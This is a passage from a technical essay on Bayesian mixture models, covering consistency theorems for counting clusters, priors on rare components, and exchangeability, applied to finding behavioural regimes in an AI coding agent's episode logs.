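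Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved a weaker conclusion for a much wider class of models. When $\alpha$ is fixed, the posterior probability of the true number of components doesn't tend to 1, whatever that number is. The result covers multivariate normal, exponential, gamma and log-normal kernels with suitable conjugate base measures, and most discrete kernels, including the Poisson.

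It is tempting to blame the prior on the number of clusters, which drifts upward like $\alpha \log n$. Miller and Harrison instead trace the problem to the prior on cluster sizes. Given that there are $s$ clusters, the probability of sizes $a_1, \dots, a_s$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_s}$$

which strongly favours very unequal sizes. If 1,000 episodes fall into two clusters, there is a 13% prior chance that one of them contains a single episode, and a 39% chance that the smaller one contains ten or fewer.

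Population geneticists had been using this posterior to count populations, for example in a sample of 216 impalas from two subspecies. Miller and Harrison consider this a misuse of the Dirichlet process mixture, not a flaw in it, because the model is excellent for estimating densities.

Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, extended the theorem to Gibbs-type priors, a broad family that includes the Dirichlet process. They had to check how much prior probability a partition loses when one observation leaves its cluster to form a new one. For the Dirichlet process, removing an observation from a cluster of size $a$ in this way divides the prior probability by $(a-1)/\alpha$, which is never more than $n/\alpha$. About $n$ different observations could be moved, which offsets the loss. Alamichel and colleagues showed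 that the loss is also at most proportional to $n$ for the other Gibbs-type priors they considered.

They also proved inconsistency for finite mixtures with more components than the true number, when the weights have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with a fixed parameter. Capping the number of components therefore doesn't solve the problem. Rousseau and Mengersen showed in 2011 that the total *weight* of the surplus components goes to zero if the Dirichlet parameters are all below $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters per component. If they are all above $d/2$, a surplus component can instead duplicate a real one and take a substantial part of its weight.

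The sparse finite mixture builds on this result. The analyst deliberately includes too many components, gives the weights a Dirichlet prior with a very small parameter, and counts the components that receive data. Grün and Malsiner-Walli found three clusters of diabetes patients with a ten-component model of this kind, using a parameter of 0.01. But the inconsistency theorem also applies when the parameter is held fixed, so the same model could produce extra clusters in a much larger sample.

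### Learning α from the data

All of these results for the Dirichlet process hold $\alpha$ fixed, whereas most analysts give it a prior. Miller and Harrison conjectured that inconsistency could still occur in that case. Ascolani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a prior on $\alpha$ restores consistency. They compare any wrong number $s$ with the true number $t$ by splitting the posterior odds into two factors:

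$$\frac{P(K_n = s \mid x_{1:n})}{P(K_n = t \mid x_{1:n})} = C(n,t,s)\, R(n,t,s), \qquad C(n,t,s) = \frac{I_s}{I_t}$$

Here $I_k$ is the average of $\alpha^k / [\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+n-1)]$ over the prior on $\alpha$. The factor $R$ contains the cluster sizes and marginal likelihoods, summed over partitions, and doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

If $\alpha$ is fixed, $C$ is $\alpha^{s-t}$ at every sample size. Miller and Harrison's proof amounts to showing that $R$ doesn't go to zero when $s$ is slightly larger than $t$. The product then can't go to zero either, so some probability always remains on too many clusters.

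With a prior on $\alpha$, the factor $C(n, t, t+j)$ equals the expected value of $\alpha^j$ given that there are $t$ clusters. Finding only a few clusters in a large data set is evidence that $\alpha$ is small, so this expectation falls roughly like $1/(\log n)^j$ as $n$ grows, which is a factor of about $1/\log n$ for each extra cluster.

That penalty grows without limit, but extremely slowly. With an exponential prior of mean 1 on $\alpha$, the factor $C$ for two clusters against one falls only from about 0.12 at 1,000 observations to about 0.07 at a million.

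A shrinking $C$ is also not enough by itself, because $R$ might grow. Ascolani and colleagues could control $R$ only under fairly strong conditions:

- The kernel is a density on the real line that is positive on a bounded interval and zero elsewhere, and components differ only in location. Uniform and truncated normal kernels qualify, but the ordinary normal doesn't.
- The components are completely separated, meaning that their intervals don't overlap at all.
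- The prior on $\alpha$ behaves like a power of $\alpha$ near zero and has a light enough upper tail. A gamma prior qualifies if its rate is high enough. For data from one uniform component, their proof needs a rate of at least 38, while Escobar and West used a rate of 4 for the galaxies. The proof gives a sufficient rate, so lower ones may also work.

Under the same conditions on the kernel and the components, the model with fixed $\alpha$ is inconsistent, so consistency depends on the prior on $\alpha$.

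The theorem does not cover several overlapping regimes measured on several features, the case that matters most for behaviour. Some of the coding agent's planning episodes will resemble quick-editing ones, so complete separation fails. Ascolani and colleagues treat a normal kernel only in an artificial example where every observation has the same value. They see no difficulty with $C$ in the general case, but nobody has good enough bounds on $R$.

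Later work sometimes cites the theorem without these conditions. *CliPS* (2026), a paper on identifying cluster distributions, cites it as showing that a Dirichlet process mixture can estimate the number of clusters consistently when $\alpha$ has a prior. That is true for the cases the theorem covers, but the question is still open for the overlapping normal components that analysts usually fit.

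Ascolani and colleagues also proved that the probability of *fewer* clusters than the true number goes to zero, and this result does cover the normal kernel. With the right kernel and enough independent data, the remaining risk is inferring too many clusters.

### Counting clusters and weighing them

In 2026 Ascolani studied how much of the data the extra clusters contain when $\alpha$ is fixed. The data again come from a finite mixture with $t$ components, and the model again uses the correct kernel. The components differ only in location and may overlap, and their locations lie in a bounded region. Normal components with a known common covariance satisfy these conditions.

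Let $w_k$ be the weight of the $k$-th piece in the stick-breaking construction. Then, for every small $\delta > 0$,

$$P\left(\sum_{k > t} w_k > n^{-1/2 + \delta} \;\middle|\; x_{1:n}\right) \to 0$$

The total weight of the inferred components after the first $t$ shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$, as does the proportion of observations assigned to them. Each true component corresponds to exactly one of the first $t$ inferred components, and the errors in its weight and location shrink at about the same rate.

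This is surprising because the prior gives no probability to a finite mixture. Ascolani explains it using the case of one true component. The model can reproduce the density by giving the first piece nearly the whole stick and placing its location near the true one. It could also divide the weight between two pieces, but then both locations must be near the true one, and the second break must take nearly all that remains of the stick. That combination has a lower prior probability, so the posterior concentrates on the simpler arrangement.

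If $\alpha$ is above some threshold, the number of clusters $K_n$ instead stays between two constant multiples of $\alpha \log n$, as it does under the prior. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 episodes reduces $n^{-1/2}$ from 3.2% to 0.1%, but it doubles $\log n$. The posterior has $t$ large clusters and a slowly growing number of small ones, whose combined share of the data tends to zero.

The threshold on $\alpha$ deserves attention. Ascolani first shows that the marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood under the true density, is at least of order

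$$n^{-(Dt + t - 1 + \alpha)/2}$$

with $D$ the number of features. The $Dt$ locations and $t - 1$ free weights contribute the same penalty as in BIC, and the infinite model adds a cost of $n^{-\alpha/2}$. Any outcome whose prior probability shrinks faster than this must also disappear from the posterior. Under the prior, the probability of having far fewer than $\alpha \log n$ clusters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-3\alpha/4}$. Comparing the two exponents, the argument works when $\alpha > 2(Dt + t - 1)$.

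For three components and eight features, the threshold is $\alpha$ above 52, while analysts often use values near 1. Ascolani says it is unclear whether the threshold is necessary. At ordinary values of $\alpha$, Miller and Harrison's theorem still rules out consistency for the usual kernels. Logarithmic growth of the posterior count is a plausible but unproved extrapolation.

Intuitively, the behaviour changes at $n^{-1/2}$ because independent data determine the weights of a mixture only to a precision of about $n^{-1/2}$. Finer details depend mostly on the prior, and the number of clusters is one of them, because a single observation can change it. Ascolani therefore attributes the inconsistency to the number of clusters being a peculiar summary of a clustering that is otherwise close to correct.

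I think this is right for someone who wants to know a policy's main habits, but it is less reassuring for a safety team looking for rare ones. In 1,000 episodes, $n^{1/2}$ is about 32, and the coding agent has only 20 loops. The comparison is rough because the theorem doesn't give the constants, but a real regime of that size could be hard to distinguish from the small spurious clusters around the large ones. In 10,000 episodes, there would be about 200 loops and $n^{1/2}$ would be 100, and the ratio keeps rising as the log grows.

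The same division between large and small weights explains why a truncated model needs more components to reproduce the full model's clustering than to estimate the density. Ascolani showed that any fixed truncation with at least $t$ components also recovers the true weights and locations at the full model's rate. But when $\alpha$ is large enough and the truncation stays below a certain multiple of $\log n$, the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over clusterings tends to 1, which means the distributions put almost all their probability on different clusterings.

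Analysts often delete the extra clusters because they are so small. Miller and Harrison objected that this abandons the Dirichlet process mixture without saying which model, if any, would justify the deletion. *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (2019) provides a justification that doesn't need a new model. Its Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm takes a mixture sampled from the posterior, merges components with nearly equal parameters, and absorbs components with very small weights into others. The number of components left is a consistent estimate if the posterior for the whole mixture converges to the truth at a known rate. Alamichel and colleagues extended this guarantee to overfitted finite mixtures and some other infinite mixtures.

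The analyst must supply the rate and a constant, which together determine what counts as "nearly equal" and "very small". For some one-dimensional location mixtures, Alamichel and colleagues could establish only a logarithmic rate, which for a normal kernel is $(\log n)^{-1/2}$, or 0.27 at a million observations. Ascolani's rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ would justify a much finer cutoff, but only under his assumptions. At any given sample size, the constant can still change the inferred number.

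### A prior on the number of components

There is a more direct option. If the number of components is finite and unknown, the analyst can put a prior on it. This model is the mixture of finite mixtures:

$$K \sim p_K, \qquad (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\gamma, \dots, \gamma), \qquad \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K \sim H$$

and each observation comes from component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, as in any finite mixture.

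Nobile proved in 1994 that a model of this kind is consistent for the number of components. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller, 2022) gives a simpler proof under weaker conditions. The prior must give positive probability to every $K$ and to every region of the weights and component parameters, and two different finite mixtures must never produce the same density. Normal kernels with unknown means and covariances qualify, as do multivariate $t$ and Poisson kernels. Components may overlap to any degree, in any number of dimensions, which is much less restrictive than the conditions for the Dirichlet process mixture.

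The proof relies on a theorem that Doob published in 1949. Roughly, if the true parameters are drawn from the analyst's prior and are identifiable, the posterior converges to them with probability 1. Convergence can still fail on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. Miller shows that for the usual priors this set also has zero volume, so the posterior converges at almost every value. The theorem can't be used to confirm that any particular value is outside the exceptional set.

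Doob's theorem allows exceptions on a set of prior probability zero. A Dirichlet process mixture's prior gives probability zero to the set of all finite mixtures, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the true number of regimes is finite. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) makes the more general point that the exceptional set can be very large when the parameter is infinite-dimensional, even with a prior that looks sensible.

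Stronger assumptions can sometimes remove the exception. *Mixture-of-Finite-Mixtures Wishart Model for Clustering Covariance Matrices* (2026) proves consistency for a kernel suited to covariance matrices, assuming the parameters lie in a compact region. It also shows that the number of clusters in the data converges to the same true value.

Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, removed the main practical objection to this model, which was that the Dirichlet process mixture had easier samplers. They showed that the mixture of finite mixtures has its own restaurant process. A new observation joins a cluster of size $a$ with probability proportional to $a + \gamma$, or opens a new cluster with probability proportional to

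$$\gamma\, \frac{V_n(s+1)}{V_n(s)}, \qquad V_n(s) = \sum_{k \ge s} \frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-s+1)}{(\gamma k)(\gamma k+1)\cdots(\gamma k+n-1)}\; p_K(k)$$

where $s$ is the current number of clusters. Computing these coefficients takes negligible time, and most samplers for the Dirichlet process mixture work after a small substitution.

The weight for opening a new cluster is always $\alpha$ in the Chinese restaurant process, but under this formula it falls roughly like $n^{-\gamma}$ as the data accumulate. One of Miller and Harrison's examples uses $\gamma = 1$ and the geometric prior $p_K(k) = 0.1 \times 0.9^{k-1}$. With these settings, after 1,000 episodes in three clusters, the weight for a fourth is about 0.011, compared with 1 for the Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 1$.

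The prior on cluster sizes also differs from that of the Dirichlet process. With $\gamma = 1$ and two clusters, every split of the 1,000 episodes into two sizes has the same prior probability, so the chance that one cluster contains a single episode is 0.2%, compared with 13% under the Dirichlet process.

Compared with the Dirichlet process, the mixture of finite mixtures makes a rare regime only slightly harder to detect if it contains a small group of episodes, but much harder if it contains just one. For a separate cluster of the coding agent's 20 loops to be as probable as one merged with the 380 quick-editing episodes, the features must favour separation by a factor of about 61 per loop, compared with 54 under the Dirichlet process. For a single odd episode among 380 others, the required factor is about 70,000, compared with 380 under the Dirichlet process. An analyst who cares about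 behaviour that has occurred exactly once should probably look for it another way.

The strictness also makes it harder for Gibbs sampling to create or remove a cluster one episode at a time, so Miller and Harrison recommend adding moves that split or merge whole clusters.

For any sequence of observations, the posterior distributions of the number of clusters and the number of components become the same as $n$ grows, so the analyst no longer has to choose between them. They can differ in small samples, and consistency doesn't make either posterior precise. For the 82 galaxies, Miller and Harrison's posterior gives five and six components a probability of 0.19 each, and the whole range from four to eight only 0.78.

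If the kernel is right, I see little reason to prefer a Dirichlet process mixture for counting. The mixture of finite mixtures lets the analyst set the prior on the number of components directly, and its consistency theorem covers the models people use in practice. Miller and Harrison are more neutral and recommend choosing the model that suits the application. They expect the Dirichlet process mixture to have advantages when the data come from infinitely many components.

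### The wrong kernel

The kernel is almost never exactly right, and Cai, Campbell and Broderick proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that the mixture of finite mixtures is then no longer consistent. Suppose the true density isn't a finite mixture of the assumed kernel, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as we like. Under mild conditions, which normal kernels satisfy, the posterior probability of *every* finite number of components tends to 0 as the amount of data grows, so the inferred number increases without bound.

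The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on densities very close to the true one. For any fixed $k$, all mixtures with at most $k$ components are at least some minimum distance from the true density, since otherwise it would itself be such a mixture. Once the posterior concentrates within that distance, every mixture with $k$ or fewer components is excluded. This holds for every $k$, however small the misspecification is.

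BIC gives a rough idea of when the extra components appear. With eight features and unrestricted normal components, it favours adding a component at 1,000 episodes only if doing so improves the log-likelihood by more than about 0.155 per episode. This threshold falls to about 0.021 at 10,000 episodes and 0.0003 at a million. A slight skew in the planning regime might therefore have no effect on the count in a short log but split the regime into several components in a long one.

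Cai and colleagues illustrated this with gene-expression data. One data set has 558 measurements for each of 3,008 cells from mouse brains, which biologists had already sorted into types. The researchers fitted the model to random subsets, each contained in the next. With 100 cells, the posterior captured the known number of types, but with more cells it shifted to larger and larger numbers. They found the same pattern in 203 samples of human lung tissue, where the smallest subsets gave the correct number.

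At each sample size, the posterior appeared to settle on a number, so an analyst with only one of those subsets would have had no warning that the number would change with more data. A narrow posterior shows that the data are informative *given the kernel*, but the number it concentrates on can still change when the amount of data doubles.

The example is limited evidence about slight misspecification, though. The model assumed that the measurements vary independently within each cell type, which is crude for genes, and Cai and colleagues say they didn't intend it as a careful model of these data. Some of the additional components might also be real subtypes that the biologists' labels combine. The theorem establishes that the count diverges in the limit, and the example shows that the growth can be visible within a few hundred or a few thousand observations when the kernel is poor.

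The theorem is about the mixture of finite mixtures, but switching back to a Dirichlet process mixture is unlikely to help. Cai and colleagues conjecture that its count diverges too, and Ascolani and colleagues expect that even a small misspecification would probably make the count diverge in their own model. Miller, whose consistency theorem is the strongest argument for the mixture of finite mixtures, recommends "extreme skepticism" about any inferred number of components for the same reason. In his view, his theorem provides only an assurance that the method is coherent.

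Specifying the kernel exactly seems practically impossible for behavioural features. The share of an agent's activity spent reading files lies between 0 and 1, and a count of repeated failures is a whole number, usually with a long upper tail, so a normal kernel can't fit either exactly. A more flexible kernel would reduce the misfit and delay the growth in the inferred number of regimes, perhaps beyond the length of any real log, but the theorem still applies unless that kernel is exactly right.

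### From infinite samples to one agent's log

A consistency theorem does not restrict the inferred number at any particular sample size. A procedure that returns seven regimes for every log shorter than a billion episodes, and uses a mixture of finite mixtures for longer logs, is useless but just as consistent as the mixture of finite mixtures. Similarly, an inconsistency theorem does not rule out a correct answer at a particular sample size, so an inconsistent model may still give the right number at 1,000 episodes.

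An agent's log can't grow forever, because developers retrain or replace agents, and pooling the logs of several versions would mix several policies. The theorems also assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Successive steps of an episode don't meet this assumption, and episodes may not meet it if the mix of tasks changes.

The theorems define $t$, the true number, as the number of components in a finite mixture of some kernel. A policy whose behaviour varies continuously, for example in how much it reads before its first edit, may have no finite $t$ for the inferred number to converge to. The inferred number then depends on how finely the sample size allows the model to divide the continuum.

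Still, the theorems help to interpret a count that rises as the log gets longer. They give two explanations that don't involve new behaviour, and the clusters can help to distinguish them. Suppose an analyst fits the model to 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 episodes drawn at random from the same log. If the large clusters keep their shares and each new cluster contains only a few episodes, the result matches the pattern that Ascolani's theorems describe for a nearly correct kernel. If the large clusters keep dividing into neighbouring pieces, the kernel is the more likely cause. A new cluster that is well separated from the others and keeps a stable share of the episodes fits neither explanation, and is the best candidate for a regime that the smaller samples missed.

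## What stick-breaking assumes about common and rare regimes

The prior influences the smallest clusters most, so its assumptions about rare regimes matter. The stick-breaking construction makes those assumptions explicit enough to compare with how a policy might behave.

### One parameter for two properties

Each break takes, on average, a fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of what remains of the stick, so the expected weights fall geometrically:

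$$E[w_k] = \frac{\alpha^{k-1}}{(1+\alpha)^k}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the expected stick-breaking weights start at 0.5 and halve each time. When $\alpha = 5$, they start at only 0.17, and each later one is five-sixths of the one before. Lee (2026) notes in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* that the weights come in size-biased order, like the order in which regimes turn up in a log. The first weight is therefore often the largest, but not always, and with $\alpha = 1$ the largest weight averages 0.62.

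A single parameter controls both how many regimes the model expects and how unequal they are. Two invented policies show why this can be a problem. The first plans before editing in 90% of episodes and has 20 rare regimes that each occur in 0.5% of episodes. The second has five regimes that each occur in 20% of episodes. For each policy, we can choose $\alpha$ to match either the number of regimes in 1,000 episodes or the chance that two episodes share a regime, which is $1/(1+\alpha)$ under the model.

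| | One dominant regime, 20 rare ones | Five equal regimes |
|---|---|---|
| True number of regimes | 21 | 5 |
| True chance that two episodes share a regime | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Expected clusters if $\alpha$ matches the chance | 2.7 ($\alpha = 0.23$) | 22.6 ($\alpha = 4$) |
| Chance if $\alpha$ matches the number | 0.22 ($\alpha = 3.65$) | 0.63 ($\alpha = 0.59$) |

No value of $\alpha$ suits either policy. At $\alpha = 3.65$, the expected number of regimes is right for the first policy, but the prior probability that any regime accounts for more than 90% of episodes is at most about 1 in 4,000.

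A prior on $\alpha$ doesn't remove the conflict. Lee examined a common default, a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 1. For 100 observations, it implies about 4.8 clusters and a 59% chance that a random observation belongs to a component with more than half of the weight. When Lee kept the expected number of clusters at five but raised the variance of that number from 5 to 20, the chance that a random observation belongs to a component with more than 90% of the weight rose from 14% to 36%. An analyst who made this change only to express less certainty about the number of regimes would also make a single dominant regime much more probable.

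### A second parameter

The Pitman–Yor process adds a discount parameter $d$, with $0 \le d < 1$. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, give its stick-breaking form:

$$v_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 - d,\; \theta + kd)$$

Here $\theta$ is a number greater than $-d$ that replaces $\alpha$ and is unrelated to the component parameters $\theta_k$. Setting $d = 0$ gives the Dirichlet process. With a positive $d$, later breaks tend to take smaller fractions, so the remaining length shrinks more slowly. For $\theta = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the expected length left after $k$ breaks is $3/(3+k)$, which is 23% after ten breaks, compared with 0.1% for a Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 1$.

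The weights of a Dirichlet process, ranked by size, have a geometric tail, while those of a Pitman–Yor process decay as a power law with exponent $1/d$. With $d = 0.5$, a Pitman–Yor component ten times further down the ranking has roughly a hundredth of the weight. The expected number of Pitman–Yor clusters in $n$ episodes grows like $n^d$ instead of $\log n$. With $d = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, it is 69 at 1,000 episodes and 224 at 10,000, compared with 7.5 and 9.8 for the Dirichlet process with the same $\alpha$.

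The extra parameter is enough for the first policy. With $d = 0.62$ and $\theta = -0.53$, the expected number of clusters in 1,000 episodes is about 21, and the probability that two episodes share a cluster is 0.81.

The second policy needs a negative $d$. De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, explain that this is possible if $\theta = m|d|$ for a whole number $m$. The model then has exactly $m$ components, whose weights have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter $|d|$. With $m = 5$ and $|d| = 10$, two episodes share a component with probability 0.22, close to the true 0.20. Putting a prior on $m$ gives the mixture of finite mixtures, with Dirichlet parameter $\gamma = |d|$.

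The analyst still has to know which kind of policy this is, or learn $d$ from the data. Balocchi and colleagues proved that when the model is correct and the type of every observation is known, $d$ can be estimated consistently but $\theta$ can't. Regime labels are hidden, which makes estimating $d$ harder. A positive $d$ also doesn't prevent miscounting, since Miller and Harrison's inconsistency theorem covers Pitman–Yor mixtures.

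### The chance that the next episode shows a new regime

A safety team may care more about whether the next episode will show a new regime than about how many regimes have appeared so far. Under the Dirichlet process, the probability of a new regime after $n$ episodes is $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 10,000 episodes, it is about 0.0001 whether the log contains one regime or 40, and regardless of how often each has appeared.

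De Blasi and colleagues proved that the Dirichlet process is the only prior of its kind (a discrete distribution with weights independent of the component parameters) for which the probability depends on the data only through $n$. They call this "too restrictive", because the number of distinct values seen so far is evidence of how varied the population is. The priors for which it depends on $n$ and the number of clusters $K_n$, but not on the clusters' sizes, are the Gibbs-type priors. These include the Pitman–Yor process, for which the probability is

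$$\frac{\theta + dK_n}{\theta + n}$$

It would be better still to use how often each regime has occurred. If 40 regimes have each occurred 250 times, that suggests the list is nearly complete, while many regimes seen only once suggest that more are to come. But finding a tractable class of priors that uses these counts is an open problem, according to Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026) in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*.

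The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next episode shows a new regime uses the regime sizes without any prior. It is the number of singletons (regimes seen exactly once) divided by $n$, the number of episodes in the log. This is reasonable because an episode picked at random from the log has that same probability of belonging to a singleton, and so of showing a regime that none of the other episodes show.

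Suppose 10,000 episodes contain 40 regimes, 15 of them singletons:

| Method | Formula | Chance of a new regime |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ | 0.0001 |
| Pitman–Yor process, $\theta = 1$, $d = 0.5$ | $(\theta + dK_n)/(\theta + n)$ | 0.0021 |
| Good–Turing | singletons$/n$ | 0.0015 |

The Dirichlet process gives a new regime a probability 15 times lower than Good–Turing does. If the labels are known, the posterior for the total weight of all unseen regimes is $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, n)$, and the probability that this weight is at least 0.0015, the Good–Turing estimate, is about 3 in 10 million. Learning $\alpha$ from the data reduces the gap somewhat. With 40 regimes, the best-fitting $\alpha$ is about 5.2 and the probability of a new regime is 0.0005, still a third of the Good–Turing estimate.

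The other two results are close because the share of types that are singletons approaches $d$ in large samples from a Pitman–Yor process, as Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) showed in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*. The product $dK_n$ is then approximately the number of singletons. In the example, 15 of 40 regimes are singletons, which suggests $d = 0.375$ rather than 0.5, and this value lowers the Pitman–Yor result to 0.0016.

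Favaro and colleagues also tested both methods on samples of size 1,000 from a power-law distribution. In the five samples they report, the true probability of a new type was between 0.092 and 0.100. The Pitman–Yor estimates, with parameters fitted to each sample, ranged from 0.087 to 0.107, and the Good–Turing estimates ranged from 0.087 to 0.108. Power-law data suit the Pitman–Yor process, so these results are weak evidence about policies that have a few common regimes and almost no others.

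Both methods are also less reliable for a mixture, where the analyst infers the labels. Miller and Harrison warn that this is very different from sampling species, whose types are visible. The spurious clusters in a Dirichlet process mixture are often singletons, and each one adds 0.0001 to the Good–Turing estimate here. If ten of the 15 singletons are spurious, the estimate should be 0.0005. The analyst should therefore read those 15 episodes before relying on the formula.

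### Regimes too rare to appear

A regime with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a probability of $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$ of being absent from a log of 10,000 independent episodes, even if its frequency never changes. The prior does not change this probability, because it affects how the analyst interprets the log, not which episodes it contains.

Good–Turing can still estimate the combined frequency of many such regimes. If the policy has 100 of them, about 37 will be absent from the log and about 37 others will appear exactly once. Those singletons contribute 0.0037 to the estimate, which is also the total frequency of the absent regimes. But if there is only one such regime and it is absent from the log, it contributes no singleton, so the estimate gives the analyst no warning that a regime was missed.

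Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate the total frequency of unseen types to within a small percentage error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Their proof starts with types whose frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and splits each of the rarer ones into two unequal parts. Two such distributions can differ only in which part of one pair is larger. If a sample contains the first part of that pair but not the second, and nothing rarer, it looks the same under both distributions, but the total unseen frequency differs by a factor of 1.4. Because the frequencies keep halving, this ambiguity recurs at larger and larger sample sizes.

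Good–Turing works in this sense for power laws, where many rare types always remain unseen. It fails for distributions with geometric tails, which the Dirichlet process assumes. An analyst who assumes stick-breaking weights gets an answer, but it comes largely from that assumption. For a single dangerous behaviour, running more episodes or choosing tasks to provoke it is likely to help more than changing the prior.

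### Near-duplicate regimes

Stick-breaking determines only the weights. Each component's parameters are drawn independently from $H$, so a new component can have nearly the same parameters as an existing one. With a normal kernel of variance 1 and base measure $N(0, 9)$, two components have a 36% chance of having means less than two kernel standard deviations apart. If two components that close have equal weights, their mixture has only one peak.

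With eight independent features, two components are unlikely to be so close by chance. But the prior doesn't penalise closeness, so it does little to stop a skewed planning regime from splitting in two.

Repulsive mixtures add a penalty for closeness. One simple version multiplies the independent prior densities by a factor for every pair of components:

$$p(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K) \propto \prod_{k} h(\theta_k) \prod_{j<k} \left(1 - e^{-\lVert \theta_j - \theta_k \rVert^2/\tau^2}\right)$$

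where $h$ is the density of $H$ and $\tau$ sets the range of the repulsion. The factor is about 0.98 for two components at distance $2\tau$, and 0.01 at distance $\tau/10$. This pairwise form comes from models of interacting particles in physics. Another form, the determinantal point process, uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities between components, which approaches zero when two components become nearly identical.

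*Approximate Inference in Continuous Determinantal Point Processes* (2013) compared independent and repulsive priors in mixtures of at most six components. The independent version used many components with large weights to describe the density, while the repulsive version is meant to describe it about as well with fewer, better separated ones. Quinlan, Quintana and Page (2017), in *Parsimonious Hierarchical Modeling Using Repulsive Distributions*, likewise report that their repulsive model discourages redundant clusters without worsening the fit.

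The drawback of a repulsive prior is mainly computational. It makes the components dependent, so the simple Gibbs updates no longer apply directly. *Determinantal point process mixtures via spectral density approach* (2017) uses reversible-jump sampling, in which some moves add or remove components and so change the number of parameters. According to *Repulsive mixtures via the sparsity-inducing partition prior* (2025), models with a determinantal prior and a random number of components need elaborate samplers because the posterior is intractable. *Bayesian Repulsive Mixture Modeling with Matérn Point Processes* (2022) offers a sampler intended to avoid reversible-jump moves, which are hard to tune.

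Repulsion has statistical drawbacks too. The analyst has to choose $\tau$, and a large value can merge real regimes that differ in only one feature, as looping and quick editing might. Repulsion between locations also doesn't stop a lone outlier from forming its own cluster far from the others. *Repulsion, Chaos and Equilibrium in Mixture Models* (2023) notes that a related approach, which penalises small weights as well as closeness, performs better.

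### The case for the Dirichlet process

Lijoi and colleagues credit Ferguson with the first prior on unknown distributions that was both broad and easy to update, the Dirichlet process, which he introduced in 1973. It gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of any distribution within the range of $H$, so it can come arbitrarily close to either of the two invented policies. It is the only prior in the broad family of normalised random measures whose posterior always stays in that family.

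This is a good argument against repulsive priors when time is short, but a weaker one against the Pitman–Yor process, which needs only small changes to the restaurant rule. An existing cluster's weight becomes $n_k - d$, and a new cluster's becomes $\theta + dK_n$.

The other defence is that data overwhelm the prior, which is largely true for big, well-separated regimes. If the five equal regimes each have 200 episodes and the labels are clear, the posterior mean for each weight is $200/(1000 + \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.59$ this is 0.1999, so the geometric pattern has almost disappeared. $\alpha$ also has little effect on whether two of these regimes merge. Separate clusters are as probable as a merged one when the features favour separation by a factor of 2.01 per episode at $\alpha = 0.59$ and 2.00 at $\alpha = 4$.

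But the model may still split large regimes, even when the data are clear enough to keep it from merging them. De Blasi and colleagues simulated 50 observations from two equally common normal components, about 20 standard deviations apart, and fitted several models, each with a prior expectation of 25 clusters. The Dirichlet process, with $\alpha = 19.2$ to match that expectation, gave two clusters a posterior probability of 0.0011, and its most probable number was nine. A Pitman–Yor process with $d = 0.73$ gave two clusters a probability of 0.46, because its prior on the number of clusters was much flatter and so had less influence on the result.

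Few analysts would expect 25 regimes in 50 episodes, so the test exaggerates the problem. But it shows that the data may not correct a confident prior on the number of regimes, even when the regimes are well separated. As with the galaxy velocities, the estimated densities differed far less than the counts.

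## Where exchangeability fails in behaviour logs, and models that keep the order

Every model so far ignores the order of the observations. In behaviour logs, this can change the inferred number of clusters, usually by increasing it.

### What it means to ignore the order

Suppose eight observations fall into two clusters, A and B. With $\alpha = 1$, the Chinese restaurant process gives the sequence AAAABBBB the probability $3!\,3!/8! = 36/40{,}320$, or about 0.0009. It gives ABABABAB the same probability because both sequences have the same cluster sizes.

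A Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before, separates the two sequences sharply. Let a two-state chain stay where it is with probability 0.9. AAAABBBB has six stays and one switch, while ABABABAB has seven switches, so the first is more probable by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9^6 \times 0.1}{0.1^7} = 9^6 = 531{,}441$$

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s what exchangeability amounts to. If a sequence could continue forever and is exchangeable at every length, its joint density has the form

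$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\; \Pi(dg)$$

Exchangeable observations behave as if someone had drawn one density $g$ at random from $\Pi$, which in a Dirichlet process mixture is the prior over mixture densities, and then drawn every observation independently from $g$. An analyst who ignores the order therefore assumes that the distribution of behaviour is the same from the first episode to the last. Under this assumption, anyone who knew that distribution would learn nothing about the next episode from the previous one.

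Four conditions together are enough to make this true of a policy's log:

- the policy is frozen while the log accumulates
- the agent has no memory of earlier episodes
- someone draws the tasks independently at random from a fixed pool
- the observations are episodes, not steps

A benchmark run can come close to meeting all four conditions. Deployed agents usually violate at least one, and a simple count can sometimes show this. If the coding agent's 20 loops are scattered at random among 1,000 episodes, the expected number of loops that immediately follow another loop is $20 \times 19 / 1{,}000 = 0.38$. A log with 12 such loops is almost certainly not exchangeable, although the count doesn't show why.

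### Steps that resemble their neighbours

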